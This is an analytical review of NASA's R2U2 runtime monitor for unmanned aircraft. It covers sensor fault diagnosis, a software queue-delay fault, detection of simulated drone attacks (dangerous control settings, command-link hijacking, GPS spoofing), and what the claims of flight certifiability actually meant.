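| Memory | 20,160 bits (0.5% of the chip) |
| Maximum clock frequency | 115 MHz |
| Evaluations of the altimeter network | 660 a second |

Control loops in aircraft typically run at 50 to 200 updates a second, so µBayes was at least three times as fast as necessary for this network. It is less clear how much larger a network could be and still run fast enough. At 115 MHz, 660 evaluations a second means about 174,000 clock cycles each, which is a lot for a circuit with six variables. The arithmetic probably does not account for all of that time.

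### How far to trust the diagnosis

Bayesian networks can use measured failure rates, but the team set the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 by hand because it judged one altimeter less reliable than the other. The diagnosis in this case does not depend on that difference. If both altimeters start at 0.9, the same evidence gives 0.12 for the laser and 0.83 for the barometric altimeter.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that a healthy altimeter never shows the wrong trend. If healthy altimeters showed the wrong trend 5% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the laser's health would fall to 0.23 instead of 0.034. The laser would still be the most likely to have failed, but an emergency procedure that starts when health drops below 0.1 would not start.

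The model also assumes level ground. If an aircraft climbs over terrain that rises faster than it does, the laser altimeter correctly shows its height above the ground decreasing while the other instruments show a climb. This is the same evidence as in the recorded failure, so the network would report a bad laser. Avoiding this error would require a terrain map or another node.

Sometimes the evidence cannot distinguish between two faults. Rozier and Schumann describe a network for the Swift's magnetometer in which a faulty sensor and a particular receiver error in the flight computer led to the same result. They proposed giving the sensor fault a higher starting probability. This ranks the two faults, but the ranking reflects only the designer's expectations and will be wrong whenever the rarer fault occurs.

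The altimeter results show that the method can identify a real fault from real data, but they come from one failure on one flight. The team did not report a false-alarm rate. Estimating one would take many hours of normal flight with a healthy sensor, including level flight and flight over hills.

### What became of the Bayesian component

Bayesian reasoning was still central to R2U2 in 2017, when Rozier and Schumann listed it and the temporal observers as the framework's two core building blocks, each available in hardware and software. They described both versions as research prototypes that they had not validated extensively.

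The current overview of R2U2 describes only temporal monitoring and does not mention Bayesian networks, but the developers may not have removed them. The 2025 powertrain system still paired R2U2 with a Bayesian network.

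## Software faults and attacks: watching without disturbing the aircraft

The takeoff rule and the altimeter diagnosis relied on commands and sensor readings that the Swift's components already exchange. Software faults and attacks are harder to monitor because much of the evidence is inside the flight computer, and an engineer has to extract it without changing how the flight software behaves or putting its certification at risk.

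### A connection that cannot transmit

The Swift's flight computer and payload computer exchange data over a serial line, and a common bus links the aircraft's components. Schumann and colleagues proposed attaching R2U2 as a separate FPGA that only receives data. A simple serial link has one wire for each direction and a shared ground. R2U2 would connect only to the receiving wire and the ground, so even a badly faulty monitor would have no wire for sending commands. An optical isolator, which passes the signal across a gap as light, could also keep electrical interference away from the flight hardware.

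This design still needs a source of data, and the team described two options. R2U2 could read the sensor data that already passes along the common bus, which leaves the flight computer unchanged, or the flight computer could send data to R2U2, which requires software on the flight computer to send it.

Neither connection existed in 2013 or 2014, when the team replayed recorded Swift data on the ground. In 2015 they still planned to build the read-only interface "in the near future", and called it a major requirement for certification and flight tests. The replays could test whether the observers and the Bayesian network gave correct answers fast enough, but not whether the connection was harmless, because R2U2 was not connected to a working aircraft.

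The choice of chip also affects the monitor's isolation. Schumann and colleagues originally planned to use FPGA hardware that the Swift already carried, which would save weight and power. But if other functions run on the same chip, the designer also has to show that the monitor cannot interfere with them.

### A nearly full file system

The first software case is a simulated design flaw. The navigation and control software, the sensor and actuator drivers, a science camera and a video transmitter all communicate through one message queue. For debugging, the system writes the header of every message to the on-board file system, and the queue waits until each write has finished. This works well while the file system is nearly empty. As it fills up, the trouble spreads:

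1. The search for free space takes longer, so each write takes longer.
2. Messages wait in the queue, including commands to the control surfaces.
3. Corrections reach the control surfaces late. A command to raise the nose may take effect when the nose is already rising.
4. The aircraft begins to oscillate up and down.

The science camera makes the delays worse because its messages pass through the same queue.

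One of the Swift's flight rules requires the system to record each control message before removing it from the queue. The system would satisfy this rule throughout the fault, because it does record every message first. The rule sets no time limit, so checking it cannot reveal that the recording takes too long.

R2U2 instead checks for the effect on the aircraft. A Fast Fourier Transform (FFT), which splits a signal into its frequencies, processes 128 altitude readings at a time. If the strength of one low-frequency band exceeds 3.5, the monitor reports an oscillation. Choosing a low band separates this slow oscillation from ordinary vibration.

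The Bayesian network combines the oscillation with evidence about the software: how full the file system is, whether the system is writing to it, whether it has reported an error, how long the queue is and whether it is growing. The file system counts as almost full above 90%.

The simulation that Schumann and colleagues described in 2013 began with an almost full file system and no other fault. The aircraft started to oscillate after about 30 seconds. A little after 100 seconds, the estimated health of the software fell sharply, while the aircraft's sensors and actuators still appeared healthy. No component had reported an error, and the separate health estimates for the file system and the queue had barely changed.

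An almost full file system still works, and a long queue may be harmless, so neither is strong evidence of a fault on its own. An oscillation could come from turbulence or a bad sensor. The network's delay node connects the state of the software to the movement of the aircraft. When the sensors look healthy and the conditions for a delay are present, a software problem becomes the best explanation.

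However, the diagnosis came about 70 seconds after the oscillation started. Part of this delay is unavoidable with this method, because a new oscillation has to grow and fill enough of the 128-reading window to cross the threshold. The team proved limits on the temporal observers' delay, but those limits do not cover this step, which takes longer when the oscillation grows slowly.

The case also favours the monitor, because the designers knew the fault in advance and built the relevant nodes into the network. They took the scenario from a 2011 report on Bayesian monitoring of software, which predates R2U2, so it tests the diagnostic method more than the FPGA or its connection. The diagnosis identifies only the software as a whole, and an engineer would still have to find the slow writes.

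### Getting data out of the flight computer

Every signal in this case except the altitude came from the flight computer's operating system. In 2013 the team wrote that they did not need to instrument the safety-critical control code. The 2015 version added the condition that the data be available on external buses, as on the Swift.

The condition matters because queue length and free disk space are internal values. Some flight computers may already publish them. On others, a program has to read the values and send them out. For disk space, this program can be separate from the control code, since an operating system can usually report free space to any program. Queue length may be harder to obtain if only the control software tracks it. Either way, the engineer adds software that takes some processor time on the flight computer. Whether this requires re-certification depends on how well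 the system separates the new program from the critical ones.

*Unobtrusive Software and System Health Management with R2U2* (Schumann and Moosbrugger, 2017) describes another way to get internal data. Its version of the framework, R2U2/E, runs the observers in parallel on a coprocessor with 16 or 64 cores. The coprocessor reads the values through shared memory, using hardware that transfers data without the main processor's help, so the flight code needs no extra calls.

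This solves the problem of instrumentation, but a chip with access to the flight computer's memory is less physically isolated than one at the end of a receive-only wire. The designer has to make sure the chip cannot write to that memory or slow down the main processor's access to it. The flight software must also run on a board with a suitable coprocessor, which an existing aircraft may not have.

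### Attacks on a small drone

For their 2015 security work, Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier used NASA's DragonEye, a drone with a 1.1-metre wingspan. Its open-source flight software, APM:Plane, did not encrypt commands from the ground station by default. The team chose it because its structure resembled that of larger aircraft and they could study its inner workings.

R2U2 ran on a Parallella, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer board with an FPGA. The design used 40% of the FPGA's registers and 64% of its lookup tables, the small memories that implement logic. These figures do not depend on the number or size of the formulas. The temporal observers ran on the FPGA, while the board's ordinary processor filtered the signals and evaluated the Bayesian network. A serial link delivered new values for up to 128 input signals every 200 milliseconds.

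The team modified the flight software to send the values to R2U2, rather than tapping the electrical signals between the components, as they had proposed for an unobtrusive monitor. The task they added had the lowest priority, made no calculations and left the existing tasks unchanged. If the flight computer was busy, the task skipped a transmission, and R2U2 logged the gap.

This instrumentation is mild and sensible for an experiment, but the same paper criticized P2V, another hardware monitor, as obtrusive because it instruments software. By that standard, the DragonEye set-up was obtrusive too. Also, if an attack crashed the flight software, the data would stop and the monitor would be unable to determine the cause.

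The paper's conclusion refers to case studies "on-board a real NASA DragonEye", but its abstract calls the results simulations. The team could run the flight software on a desktop computer with a simulated aircraft or on the DragonEye's original flight computer in a laboratory, and they could also run experiments on the aircraft itself. They did not say that any of the three published results came from a real flight.

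| Case | Origin of the data | Was R2U2 flying? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff rule and laser altimeter | Recorded Swift flights | No, replayed on the ground |
| Nearly full file system | Simulation | No |
| Dangerous control settings | Simulation | No flight reported |
| Hijack through the command link | Simulation | No |
| False GPS signals | Simulated flight with real flight computer | No |

#### Dangerous control settings

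A ground station can change the settings of the autopilot's control loops. This is normal during preparation, but an extreme value sent in flight can make the aircraft oscillate. Dangerous commands can come from an operator's mistake as well as from an attacker. In 2000, the pilot of a Predator drone accidentally sent a command that erased its flight parameters and radio frequencies, and the $3.7 million aircraft crashed.

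The detection rule looks for a settings command *C* followed by a lasting oscillation *O*:

□(*C* ∧ ◇[0,1200] □[0,300] *O*)

At five ticks a second, the oscillation must begin within four minutes of the command and last for one minute. A second rule, for faster oscillations, shortens these times to 100 and 40 seconds. As in the file-system case, an FFT detects the oscillation, here from the aircraft's pitch.

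The printed formula is wrong because its outer "always" requires a settings command at every tick, which would not happen even during an attack. The useful pattern is the part inside the brackets, which should trigger an alarm whenever it is true.

In the simulation, one malicious setting caused a slow oscillation that lasted nearly eight minutes, and a later one caused a smaller, faster oscillation. R2U2 detected both. But the rule cannot distinguish an attacker from a careless operator, since both would send the same command and produce the same movement. It also needs a minute of slow oscillation to confirm the pattern, which may be too long if the movement is violent.

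#### Hijack through the command link

In the second attack, a hostile ground station tried to take over the drone. Four rules described normal traffic on the command link:

- The drone receives no more than one bad packet in any two seconds.
- It receives no unusual commands, such as requests for its settings, between takeoff and landing.
- Navigation commands do not continue without a break for more than six seconds.
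- Other unusual repeated commands do not continue for more than 12 seconds.

A violation of one rule proves little, since bad packets, for example, may come from a poor radio link. The Bayesian network therefore combined the four results.

When the team later repeated the attack with revised rules, the estimated probability of an attack began at 3%. A burst of bad packets raised it only to 8%. Unusual repeated commands then raised it to 63%, and dangerous commands to 98%. In the middle of the attack it fell to 40%, because the rule for bad packets covered only the previous 100 seconds and the burst was older than that. A flood of navigation commands then raised it to 95%. Because the network has no memory of its own, the designer's choice of time windows determined how long each piece of evidence counted.

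#### False GPS signals

In the third attack, counterfeit GPS signals led the drone away from its route while its reported position still looked correct. The monitor had no access to the true position, so it compared the GPS position with the movement measured by the inertial sensors, which outside radio signals cannot affect. As the false position drifted, the two diverged, and R2U2 reported spoofing when the difference crossed a threshold.

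Weak GPS reception among mountains or tall buildings can produce a similar difference. The team proposed adding other evidence, such as a sudden loss of satellites or a change in signal strength, but the simulation did not include realistic signal strengths.

#### What the attack tests left out

Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier argued that the separate FPGA was highly resilient to attack because nobody could reprogram it during flight. That protects the monitor's rules but not its data, which in these tests came from the flight software. An attacker who controlled that software could send R2U2 normal-looking values. The researchers excluded this possibility by assuming that all attacks arrived by radio and that the flight software was not compromised.

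The team tuned the rules by trial and error on their own test runs, including some designed to provoke false warnings, and published one run for each attack. They did not report how often the rules would raise a false alarm or miss an attack. They spent about 26 hours writing and correcting the rules and models for all three cases, and another 90 hours on set-up and simulation. They called this manual work a major bottleneck, so the system did not yet fully meet the goal of being easy for test engineers to use.

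### What "flight-certifiable" meant

The team's 2014 paper on the FPGA version used "flight-certifiable" in its title to mean that R2U2 ran on a standard FPGA and satisfied the three design goals, which made it suitable for use on board an aircraft. The term described the design, which no authority had approved.

R2U2's receive-only connection strongly supports the claim that adding it does not invalidate the certification of the existing flight software. Whether R2U2 itself could pass certification is a separate question, which would require evidence about its own code, circuits and development process. The 2015 security paper made the stronger claim that the system met "stated FAA requirements", referring to the US aviation regulator. It named realizability and unobtrusiveness as such requirements but cited no regulation that contained them.

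In 2015, Schumann and colleagues listed certification and flight tests on the Swift as their "next goals", so the 2014 design had not yet led to certification. The errors that Aurandt and colleagues found in the queue code in 2025 show why the second claim needs separate evidence, since a monitor that cannot disturb the aircraft can still fail to deliver a verdict.

### Later deployments and automatic response

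The work on Robonaut2, NASA's humanoid robot, tested realizability under tighter limits than on the drone. With the rewritten observers, R2U2 fitted on the chip in the robot's knee. This supports the claim that R2U2 can run on existing hardware, but the monitor no longer ran on a dedicated chip.

NASA engineers also used R2U2 in design work on the control software for the Lunar Gateway, a space station planned for orbit around the Moon. The station has not flown, so this work provides no evidence from a mission. Kulkarni and Schumann's 2025 powertrain system used R2U2 for unmanned aircraft again.

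The early versions of R2U2 could detect a problem but not respond to it. Schumann and colleagues left the response to future work, which could range from simple recommendations after a component failure to fully autonomous decisions. The hijack simulation showed why a response matters, because even an operator who noticed the attack had no simple way to stop it short of deliberately crashing the drone. The attacker's commands immediately replaced the operator's.

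R2U2 cannot trigger an automatic response over a receive-only connection. For the flight computer to change course or ignore a hostile command based on R2U2's results, it would need new software and a connection that carries those results to it. A false alarm could then affect the flight. The team planned versions for specific aircraft that would use the results in real time while remaining certifiable. In later work on CySat-I, a small satellite built at Iowa State University, R2U2 triggered automatic fault recovery. The satellite's designers could plan for the monitor's output from the start.
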